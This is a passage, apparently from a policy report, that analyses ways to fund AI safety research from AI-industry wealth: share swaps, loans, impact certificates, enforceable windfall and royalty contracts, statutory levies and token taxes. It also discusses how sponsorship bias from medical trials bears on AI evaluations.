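In the last row, each project still has a 5 percent chance of success overall, but its chance is 10 percent if the idea is right and zero if it is wrong. A larger fund barely reduces a risk that all its projects share.

Spreading the payments over three developers would reduce the risk of losing them all if defaults were independent. With a 20 percent chance of default each, all three would default less than 1 percent of the time. But, as with royalties, a fall in AI prices could hurt them all at once. A drug fund has more protection because demand for cancer drugs and heart drugs doesn't fall at the same time. An AI safety fund would gain more protection from adding a few payers outside the industry, such as governments, than from adding another thousand projects.

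### Swaps and loans against shares

Many potential donors own shares in AI developers that they can't yet sell. Anthropic's listing only partly solved this problem. Of the 980 million shares in the offering, existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million, and Anthropic sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Employees could sell some more shares once trading began, but agreements called lock-ups still cover most of their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders' for up to 365. Some lock-ups could end earlier, after the company reports its results, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

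Donors who wait for a lock-up to end may get a lower price if many holders sell at once. The listing put only 1.1 billion shares on the market, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that holders will be free to sell about 1.3 billion more between mid-December and early February, and another 1.7 billion after the company's annual results.

In 2025, when Anthropic was still private, the funding platform Manifund proposed that employees swap their shares for another donor's cash. Its example uses a company valuation of $60 billion:

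1. An employee called Alice puts $25,000 of Anthropic shares into a charitable account. Anthropic adds three times as much, which makes $100,000.
2. A donor called Dave puts $100,000 in cash into another account.
3. They swap. Alice immediately gives the cash to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.
4. Dave's account holds the shares. If they are worth five times as much in 2028, he can give $500,000 to charity.

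In hindsight, Alice would have given up a lot of growth by choosing the swap. Anthropic's valuation rose 25-fold by the time it listed, so her shares could have been worth up to $2.5 million, less the dilution from new shares. The swap would have been the better choice only if a dollar of funding in 2025 did more good than all the later dollars it could have grown into. But she couldn't have known at the time how much the valuation would rise, and the swap would have protected her gift if Anthropic had failed.

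The swap may also bring in less new money than it seems to, because Dave was already planning to donate. If he would have given his $100,000 to a safety laboratory in 2025 anyway, the field as a whole would be no better funded that year. It would gain early money only if he had meant to save his cash or give it to another cause.

Manifund noted in April 2025 that Anthropic was not very interested and was working on a different arrangement for employees' donations. Now that the company is listed, Alice could sell her shares on the open market once her lock-up ends. Until then she probably couldn't use a swap either, because many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

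A loan would let a donor raise cash and still benefit if the shares rose. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of shares and borrows $300 million against them. The lender can demand more collateral if the loan exceeds half the value of the shares, which would happen if the shares fell by more than 40 percent. If the foundation had no other collateral to offer, the lender could sell the shares while the price was low. Anthropic's shares fell 21 percent between their first trade, at $111.50, and the close of their third day.

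The lender needs a claim on the shares, not just a donor's intention to give. Anthropic's filing, which Canelakes quotes, describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

### What lenders wanted from Anthropic

Creditors have already lent tens of billions of dollars against Anthropic's future payments, but the loans were for computing equipment. The largest loan that Epoch AI describes totals $34.5 billion. Investors lend to a company created to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Much of the money for this and for related data centres was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

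To protect themselves, the lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the chips. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom must then cover the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee? | Interest |
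|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first part | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| Senior, second part | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| Junior | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The guarantee is worth at most the full gap of 2.75 percentage points, because the senior lenders are also repaid first. Google similarly covers part of the losses on the data centres that will house the chips if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings, stops paying. Developers of the five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion. Epoch AI gives the interest rate for only one site, where lenders charged 7.75 percent even with Google's support.

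Other borrowing has been more expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. An unpaid debt at 9 percent interest doubles in about eight years.

These loans are good evidence that investors will lend against a developer's future revenue, since the junior lenders accepted Anthropic's promise to pay without Broadcom's backing. But even those lenders have a claim on chips that someone else could use, whereas a lender who financed safety research couldn't repossess a published paper. Broadcom and Google also have a reason to guarantee the debt, because they profit when developers use more chips, and no supplier has a comparable interest in safety research.

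A foundation or government could act as guarantor instead. If its guarantee reduced the interest rate from 8.5 to 5.75 percent, ten annual payments of $100 million would be worth $745 million today instead of $656 million. The guarantor would pay only if the developer defaulted, but it would need to keep money in reserve for that.

### Impact certificates

*Impact Markets*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares another way of raising early money to venture capital. A researcher funds a project by selling investors an impact certificate, a tradable claim on whatever a charitable funder later pays for the work. If the project turns out well, the funder buys the certificate and the investors make a profit. If it fails, they lose their money. Paying for finished work according to how valuable it proved is called retroactive funding.

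The system makes sense when investors can judge a project better than the funder can. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, by the founders of an early certificate market, gives two examples of a project that costs $1 million and takes a year.

| | Proven project | Untested project |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's estimate of the chance of success | 99% | 10% |
| Investor's estimate | 99.5% | 20% |
| Most the funder would pay for a success | $1.01 million | $10 million |
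| Investor's average payout | About $1 million | $2 million |

The funder would pay $10 million for a guaranteed success because it would otherwise expect to fund ten such projects, at $1 million each, to get one. An investor who correctly estimates a project's chance of success at 20 percent doubles the money on average. The investor earns almost nothing on the proven project, so an ordinary grant is simpler for that one.

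The length of the wait also affects how much a funder must offer, as it does with a capped royalty. A funder that waited a decade to see which safety papers mattered would have to offer much more than one that paid sooner.

*Chaining Retroactive Funders* also proposes that a start-up promise to buy research from earlier funders if it becomes rich. The start-up pays nothing if it fails, and investors can back research across a field without guessing which company will win. An AI developer could similarly promise to buy safety research from earlier funders, perhaps once its revenue passes a set level. If a fifth of the earlier purchases had proved worthless by then, the developer would have to pay 125 percent of the original price for the rest for the earlier funders to break even.

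Trials have been small. In *The Retroactive Funding Landscape*, Drescher (2023) describes several, including a Manifund round for forecasting projects in which investors bought stakes that funders could later buy from them. Tens of thousands of hypercerts, which are certificates in a standard format, were in circulation by then, but their number is a poor guide to how much anyone paid for them.

Donors registered on Drescher's own platform, AI Safety Impact Markets, had combined annual budgets of $390,000, which they might give but had not spent on certificates. The platform did not yet let investors make a profit, because selling shares in a project's impact raises difficult legal questions. It recommended charities instead, giving more weight to donors whose earlier choices had turned out well. Separately, an early cryptocurrency investor gave about $40,000 to people working on AI alignment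 and committed roughly $200,000 more. The investor planned to sell the impact of the successful projects once a market existed.

What these markets have lacked most is buyers. By the time a funder considers paying, the research is finished and everyone can use it, so each funder has a reason to let someone else pay. A funder with limited money may also prefer to hire a researcher for new work. A founder of an early market said they could not find any more retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

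### Why investors might back harmful projects

An investor in certificates can't lose more than the purchase price, however much damage the project does. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that this could attract money to dangerous work.

Suppose a project costs $1 million. It has a 50 percent chance of doing $10 million of good and a 50 percent chance of doing $20 million of harm. On average it does $5 million of net harm, so a careful grantmaker would turn it down. But if a funder pays $10 million whenever the project turns out well, investors receive $5 million on average for their $1 million. In AI, such a project might be an experiment that could reveal how to control a dangerous ability but also teach others how to build it.

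The founders of that early market proposed that funders never pay more for a project than informed people would have expected it to be worth at the start. Under this rule, the certificate in the example would be worth nothing, even after a lucky result, because the project's expected value was negative. Funders would have to judge the risk as it looked before the work began, which is difficult once they know how the work turned out.

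The rule also fails if only some funders follow it. A certificate is worth whatever the most generous future buyer will pay. Investors might therefore back a project that every current funder condemns if they think one of a hundred future funders will approve of it. A harmful project's price would be a tenth of its value to an approving buyer only if investors put the chance of finding such a buyer at roughly 10 percent.

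Supporters reply that few investors will tie up large sums for years in the hope of finding a careless buyer, and that ordinary grantmakers also fund projects that turn out to be harmful. Both points are fair, but a grantmaker has a reason to consider the possible harm, whereas an investor interested only in profit has none. The risk would be smaller if an independent panel had to approve each project before anyone could sell certificates in it.

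### When AI wealth falls

Bonds, pools, loans and certificates can make money available sooner, but most of it would still come from a few AI companies and their owners. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was already concentrated in early 2025, when more than half of it came through what is now Coefficient Giving.

The collapse of FTX shows how quickly a major source of money can disappear. Its philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. By the middle of that year, the fund had committed about $130 million. FTX's bankruptcy that November left many grantees without money they had been promised, and the fund's staff resigned.

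Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. After FTX collapsed, total funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it. One participant in the field guessed that hundreds of people had made career decisions they would not have made without FTX's money. Lawyers for the bankrupt company also tried to recover donations that grantees had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million. The Future Fund had also paid for the work behind *Chaining Retroactive Funders*.

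A court later convicted FTX's founder of fraud, and nothing comparable has emerged about the leading AI developers. But donations made in shares can lose value without wrongdoing. When Anthropic's shares traded at about $95, its public benefit fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching donations were together worth roughly $156 billion. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth about $144 billion, according to Canelakes. The $12 billion drop is almost 70 times what Longview moved in the first half of 2026.

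AI share prices can fall because of competition, debt or cheaper rival models while AI systems keep improving. A developer short of cash might then cut its own safety research just as outside laboratories lost their donors. Each remaining dollar would do more good, which gives donors a reason to sell some of their AI shares early and hold other investments. A crash caused by stalled AI progress would arguably matter less, since safety research would be less urgent.

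Suppose a donor has $1 billion in one developer's shares and wants to give a laboratory $100 million a year for five years. If the donor sells $500 million of shares at the start and keeps the proceeds in safe bonds, the laboratory can hire staff for all five years. If the donor sells only enough for each year's grant, and the shares fall 80 percent after the first grant, the remaining $900 million becomes $180 million. That pays for the second year and most of the third, after which the laboratory has to lay off staff.

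## Binding a developer to pay years later

A developer gets most of the benefit of a promise early, as cash or goodwill, while the payments come years later, if at all. By the time it is rich enough to owe them, only the cost remains. Suppose a developer promises 1 percent of its revenue in any year when revenue reaches $200 billion, and expects a one in ten chance of a single such year. The expected cost of the promise is about $200 million. If that year arrives, the developer owes at least $2 billion, and its managers and shareholders at that point may have gained nothing from the promise.

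A financier who foresees this will advance little money unless somebody can make the developer pay.

### From public statements to statutes

The table lists the main kinds of commitment, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The developer's managers | Usually nobody |
| Board policy | The board | Usually nobody outside the company |
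| Charter provision | The board and shareholders, by a vote | Shareholders |
| Contract with a third party | Both parties together, or a bankruptcy court | The other party |
| Money or shares already transferred | Only a court, in unusual cases | The recipient already has them |
| Statute | The legislature | The government |

A charter provision is less binding than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so a laboratory that had been counting on the money could not sue. OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits was part of its legal structure and ended when OpenAI changed that structure.

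A transfer binds a developer only to the extent that the recipient is independent of it. Anthropic wholly owns its public benefit fund, so putting shares into the fund binds the company less than giving them to an outside charity would. A statute can require payment from developers that never agreed to it, but a later legislature can repeal the statute.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, in practice time on AI chips.

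The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later acquire. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then and eventually had a million, the pledge would have covered 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of the later total.

The team reportedly never received close to the promised 20 percent of computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to one of them, nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate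 that the leaders and many colleagues left "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. The article, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, also reports that the company's chief technology officer told one of the team's leaders that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for profitable work.

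These percentages can't be compared directly with the pledge, because they seem to refer to all of OpenAI's computing power. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 2 percent of it would have equalled 4 percent of the July 2023 total. That is still far below 20 percent, but OpenAI could say it had until July 2027 to provide the rest.

In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI about its pledge of computing power. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman then described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The original announcement partly supports his description, since OpenAI said there that it expected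 many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and "safety efforts" could include routine testing of current products.

A researcher who joined OpenAI because of the pledge might have tried to enforce it, but a court would first have had to decide what it meant. An enforceable version would have stated how many chip-hours were due each year, which work qualified, who would check compliance, and what OpenAI would owe if it fell short.

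### The windfall clause as a contract

In their work on the windfall clause, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the most thorough legal analysis of a developer's long-term promise. Their analysis mainly concerns Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

Delaware's courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide to whether a company's gift to charity is reasonable. In one case they approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, although one side valued the gift at 15 to 17 percent of the company's income and the other at 7 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's gift.

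Facebook's share options illustrate their argument that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing. In 2005, a few months after investors had valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave its chief executive options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant would have been absurd pay for 2005 if anyone had known the outcome, but it was probably reasonable at the time.

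This argument works better for an unlikely windfall than for a royalty the developer expects to pay. The 10 percent guide is also little help to a developer with no taxable income. Its directors would do better to defend a royalty as payment for something the company receives, such as research or cash, than as a gift.

The promise becomes an ordinary contract if the other side gives something in return. In the windfall clause, the other side is a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on, which might agree to set up charitable programmes and publicise the developer's role in them. A promise to give money for nothing in return can also be binding, because many American courts enforce promises to charities. Courts in California and New York also require that somebody acted on the promise. A laboratory that had signed a lease or hired ten researchers because of the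 promise would have good evidence that it did.

The distributor could sue if the developer didn't pay. A laboratory hoping for a grant from the distributor probably could not, unless the contract gave it that right. The distributor therefore needs to be independent of the developer and able to afford a long case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the developer pay the distributor's legal fees. They also worry that the distributor might misuse the money, since usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for doing so. One remedy is to name an outside party in the distributor's charter with the right to monitor its managers and sue them.

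Shareholders who object to the clause would have about three years from the signing to challenge it. Later payments would not restart this period, so a developer that signed in 2027 would be fairly safe from such a lawsuit by 2030, even if it paid nothing until 2035. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party.

No court has considered a windfall clause. A company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find loopholes, overwhelm its opponents in court or bribe officials. They suggest choosing a country with reliable courts and giving the distributor both shares in the company and access to any AI system that would help the company in litigation.

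### What bankruptcy does to a royalty

A valid contract may be worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. The leading example is the bankruptcy of the drug company Mallinckrodt. In 2001 a predecessor of Sanofi sold the rights to the medicine Acthar Gel to a small company, Questcor, for $100,000 and a royalty of 1 percent on annual sales above $10 million. The royalty had no end date. Mallinckrodt bought Questcor in 2014 and filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

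Mallinckrodt asked the bankruptcy court to release it from future royalties while it continued to sell the drug. The court agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. Sanofi's predecessor had sold the drug outright in 2001 and kept only a promise of payment. The courts therefore treated the future royalties as a debt from that sale, even though the drug sales that would trigger them had not happened yet. This made Sanofi an unsecured creditor, with no claim on any particular asset. The appeals court noted that the seller could have licensed the drug instead, or kept a security interest in it.

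The case alarmed investors who had bought royalties without security. *Unsecured Synthetic Royalties May Be Returning* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a market freeze that lasted several years. Two recent deals suggest that some investors will accept the risk again.

In the hypothetical deal where a financier advances $100 million and collects up to $200 million, about $160 million remains unpaid after three years. If the developer then went bankrupt and unsecured creditors received 10 percent of what they were owed, the financier would get at most $16 million. If it had a security interest in assets worth $120 million, it would collect that sum first and then 10 percent of the remaining $40 million, for a total of $124 million.

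In a true sale, other creditors should have no claim on the financier's share of the revenue. According to Gibson Dunn, 71 percent of synthetic royalty deals in 2024 and 2025 were true sales, and they made up 91 percent of the total deal value. Many buyers copied a 2020 deal in which Royalty Pharma paid BioCryst $125 million for a share of one drug's sales and also took some collateral. But Gibson Dunn warns that a secured loan may be more predictable in bankruptcy, where true sales remain untested.

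Collateral and ownership of a share of revenue both protect a financier less when the company is an AI developer. The developer's models soon lose their value as collateral. A royalty on total revenue depends on the developer continuing to buy computing power and train new models, so a bankruptcy judge might hesitate to treat it as something the financier already owns.

### Takeovers, affiliates and the meaning of AI revenue

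The royalty Questcor owed survived when Mallinckrodt bought the company, and ended only when Mallinckrodt went bankrupt. A buyer that acquires a whole AI developer generally takes on its contracts, but one that buys only the developer's models and customer accounts may leave the royalty with a company that has little revenue to pay it.

The windfall clause covers a sale of the business by counting the proceeds as profit. That wouldn't work for a royalty on revenue, because the price of a business isn't sales revenue. The contract should require the buyer to take over the royalty or pay it off. If $160 million remained under the return cap, for example, the developer could owe a settlement out of the sale price before its shareholders received anything.

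A developer can also move revenue to an affiliate without selling anything. Suppose it licenses its model to the affiliate for $1 billion, and the affiliate sells access to customers for $10 billion. A royalty of 1 percent on the developer's own revenue would bring in $10 million instead of $100 million. As with the windfall clause, the contract should cover the whole corporate group and count only revenue from outside customers.

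Defining AI revenue is harder for a company with many products. Google uses AI in its search engine, advertising and office software, and could claim that customers pay mostly for the parts that don't use AI. If the price of an office subscription rose from $25 to $30 a month when AI was added, a royalty might apply to the whole $30 or only to the $5 increase. If the AI features were added for free, it might apply to nothing. A contract could set in advance the percentage of each product's revenue that counts as AI revenue. It could also use a measure such as the computing power that the AI features consume, though the developer would then have to let an auditor see its records of that use.

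### Britain's gambling levy

A government can compel payment instead of relying on promises, and Britain now does so for research on gambling harm. For years, licensed gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but they could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. In 2019 five of the largest operators promised to raise their contributions to 1 percent of gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. The voluntary contributions were still uneven and hard to plan around, and many researchers and health officials did not want to depend on the industry. NHS England stopped taking the industry's money in 2022.

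The government replaced the voluntary system with a statutory levy in April 2025. Online betting companies and online casinos pay 1.1 percent of gross gambling yield, betting shops and physical casinos pay 0.5 percent, and some smaller businesses pay as little as 0.1 percent. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, distributes the research money, so gambling companies have no say in which projects receive it.

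The first bills were due in October 2025, so it is too early to judge whether the research has reduced harm. The levy quickly displaced the old system, and GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary money, announced that it would close by March 2026. A levy on AI developers could similarly end their voluntary giving, and laboratories that relied on it would need funding during the changeover.

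Britain's top rate, applied to the $27 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026, would raise $297 million. A 20 percent share for research would be $59 million, nearly six times the developers' joint AI Safety Fund.

In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose the levy, but no government used it for almost 20 years. A legislature could create a similar power over AI developers and state in advance how much they would have to pay voluntarily to avoid a levy. Without a deadline, developers could keep offering just enough to postpone it.

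### Insurance fees and matched research funding

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory payment based on danger rather than sales. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. In return, developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 percent, for example, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion. Research that halved the risk would cut the fee by $500 million.

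The estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers. Respondents would be paid more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which rewards honesty if most other people are honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and would fine any developers that colluded.

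Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which matches private contributions according to how widely a project is supported. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The government pays the difference between this total and what the developers gave.

| Contributions to a project | Project receives | Government pays |
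|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Two developers give $4 million and $1 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Four developers give $1 million each | $16 million | $12 million |

The formula counteracts the temptation to let others pay. In the last row, if one developer gives slightly more, the project receives about $4 for each extra dollar. The developer therefore gains from contributing more as long as a dollar of research is worth at least 25 cents to it. If the research is worth the same to all four developers, they stop contributing more when another dollar of research is worth $1 to the four combined. Without matching, each would stop once an extra dollar of research was worth less than $1 to it alone, and the research would get too little money.

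The formula counts only benefits to the contributors. Trout's fees are meant to correct this by making developers pay for the risk they impose on the public. However, a project that embarrassed every developer might attract no contributions and so no matching money. A developer could also cheat by splitting its $4 million among four affiliates posing as separate contributors, which would raise the match from zero to $12 million. Because there would be only a handful of real contributors, the government could check their ownership fairly easily, but the contributors could also coordinate easily.

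### Token taxes and required safety shares

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study a tax on those charges. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so sales between businesses would be exempt. This would avoid taxing the same service several times, but it would leave out much of the revenue of a developer like Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses.

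Developers would pay the tax directly to the government. Cloud companies would work out how much each developer owed and report it, because they run the computers and can check how many tokens a developer has processed. They would begin with tests that don't require access to the model. If those failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the system directly as a last resort. This arrangement is less reassuring when the cloud company is also the developer, as Google is, because the company would in effect be auditing itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a combined company.

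According to a funding appeal on Manifund, the American congressman Greg Casar has mentioned the paper in an interview, and Tom Steyer included a token tax in his programme for governor of California. But the tax is mainly meant to replace taxes on wages and help people who lose work to AI. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg offers his company DuckDuckGo's support for a 10 percent surcharge, with the money held in a protected fund for displaced workers. Safety research would need its own share, written into the law. A 5 percent share of a token tax that raised $2 billion would provide $100 million.

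A government could also require developers to spend computing power on safety instead of paying a tax. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests such a requirement as one way to slow the development of more capable models. Developers would have to devote perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety work that outsiders can see, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this commitment would grow with the company, and regulators would monitor it. They would still have to decide what counts as safety work, and independent laboratories would benefit only if the law gave them part of the computing time.

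### Objections to a levy

Developers may pass a levy on to their customers. A 1 percent levy on a $20 subscription would add up to 20 cents a month, which few people would notice, but a 10 percent token tax would add up to $2 and might discourage useful work. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that economists still need to estimate how much customers would pay and how much useful activity the tax would prevent. A levy passed on to customers would still fund research, but it would weaken the claim that AI companies are paying for the risks they create.

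A developer might also move abroad. Basing the levy on where customers are removes most of the advantage of moving. Britain's gambling levy works this way, because an online casino needs a British licence to serve British customers wherever it is based. Customers who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers are harder to cover, because they make no taxable purchase. Such models are some months behind the best ones, so a small levy would probably drive away few customers who need the strongest systems. A large levy might push more of these customers towards models that nobody monitors. Governments that host the leading developers could also retaliate against countries that taxed those developers.

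Politicians may spend the levy's revenue on something else. American states have spent only a few percent of their revenue from tobacco taxes and legal settlements on preventing smoking. Weinberg's protected fund would make diversion harder, but the legislature that creates it can also change its rules. It could also leave the fund alone and cut the existing research budget by as much as the fund provides. Giving an independent research body a fixed share for several years, and publishing total spending on safety research before and after the levy, would at least make any diversion visible.

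A developer that had already signed a royalty contract could pay for safety research twice, once through the royalty and once through a levy. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting an appropriate tax replace payments under the windfall clause, with an independent body deciding whether a particular tax qualifies. A royalty contract could similarly let the developer deduct only the part of a levy that goes to safety research. If a developer owed $10 million under its royalty and paid a $50 million levy, of which 10 percent went to safety research, it would still owe $5 million. The financier would lose half of that year's payment unless the contract let it collect the rest later.

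## How repayment from AI revenue changes incentives

Even if a developer honours a contract to pay for safety research, the contract can make the research worse by changing what researchers gain from their findings. The effect depends on who collects the royalty. In the hypothetical deal with a royalty of 0.02 percent, the institute receives $100 million at the start and the financier collects the royalty, so the institute earns nothing extra if the developer's sales grow. It may still hope for a second deal, which gives it a reason not to upset the developer. If the institute held the royalty itself, it would also gain directly from higher sales.

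### Research that helps sales

Suppose an institute collects the 0.02 percent royalty and can hire one more team. The team could make chatbots more reliable, which would add $1 billion to the developer's annual sales. Or it could investigate whether the next model is too dangerous to release, which might cost the developer $5 billion in sales. The first project would bring the institute $200,000 a year, and the second could cost it $1 million. An institute with a budget of $20 million could ignore these sums. With a royalty of 1 percent, the sums would be $10 million and $50 million, and an institute that chose the second project might have to close.

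Commercial interests appear to shape developers' safety research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers from three leading developers by topic. They found that 39 percent were on improving human feedback, which also helps to sell products. Only one was about creating a model with a fault, such as deception, to study it. None dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems interacting or with ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

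Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a developer's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They saw little reason for developers to do much more work on faulty models built for study, interactions between AI systems, or new designs that are safe from the start.

This evidence is indirect. The count is more than two years old and omits unpublished work, some of which developers hold back so that attackers can't learn from it. Nearly a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, which probably did much less than human feedback to sell products at the time, so commercial value can't explain the whole pattern. Developers' staff also wrote the papers, not outsiders funded by a royalty, so the papers are a better guide to what a developer might ask for if it had a say in an institute's research. Having a say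 is one of the benefits that might persuade a developer to sign, but a funder could instead offer early warning of weaknesses and leave the choice of topics to the institute.

### Financiers and delayed releases

A financier that has already advanced the money gains from AI sales, especially early ones, but not from good research unless payment depends on a test. It might therefore lobby against rules that slow releases, or let an institute know that a critical report would make another advance less likely.

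A return cap weakens this interest. In the main royalty example, the developer's revenue starts at $50 billion and grows by 30 percent a year. Suppose a safety problem delays a model and revenue stays at $50 billion for a second year before growth resumes.

| Financier's position | Steady growth | One flat year |
|---|---|---|
| Capped royalty: total received | $200 million, by year 8 | $200 million, by year 9 |
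| Capped royalty: annual return | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| Uncapped royalty: total after eight years | $239 million | $186 million |

With the cap, the financier eventually receives the same total, and its only loss comes from the delay. Without the cap, it is $53 million behind after eight years, and the gap keeps growing.

The financier also has some reason to want safe products, since a catastrophe could end the developer's sales. But a financier still owed $160 million can't lose more than that, even if the disaster costs the public hundreds of billions. Like the developer, it has too little financial interest in safety because its losses are limited.

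Ordinary grants from AI wealth create a similar conflict of interest. If a critical report lowers a developer's share price by 10 percent, a foundation with $1 billion of the shares loses $100 million. As Stan observed, independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. A small, capped royalty would probably create a weaker conflict than a large shareholding.

### Sponsorship bias in medical research

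An evaluator paid by the developer whose models it tests has the most direct conflict of interest. It could soften a finding, choose an easier test or leave a bad result unpublished. Medicine has a long record of a similar problem, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference.

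Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A checklist of sound methods might therefore also miss a biased AI evaluation.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders, to test whether sponsors' drugs do better in trials because they really are better. Across all the drugs in the sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was involved, and its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39 to 67 percent. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor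 did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other reforms happened around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

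Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those that combined industry money with other sources. Only one of the 303 trials with only industry funding had already shared its data. These percentages don't measure bias directly, because the two groups may have tested different treatments and successful trials may attract more citations.

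Not every analysis finds that industry funding affects results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found that cardiovascular trials with and without industry money reported benefits of almost the same size, with a ratio of 1.01. However, only 12 percent of the trials had no industry money, so the analysis could have missed a real difference.

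AI developers could bias the public evidence about their models by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the flattering ones. If payment were guaranteed, a developer would have less power over an evaluator than a drug company has over a researcher who hopes for another contract. But the developer could still withhold access to unreleased models, which evaluators need, whereas a medical researcher can usually buy an approved drug to test.

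Evaluators could still be biased if they stopped taking developers' money. An institute whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Registering tests in advance and publishing every result would help against bias toward either kind of result.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's conflict of interest

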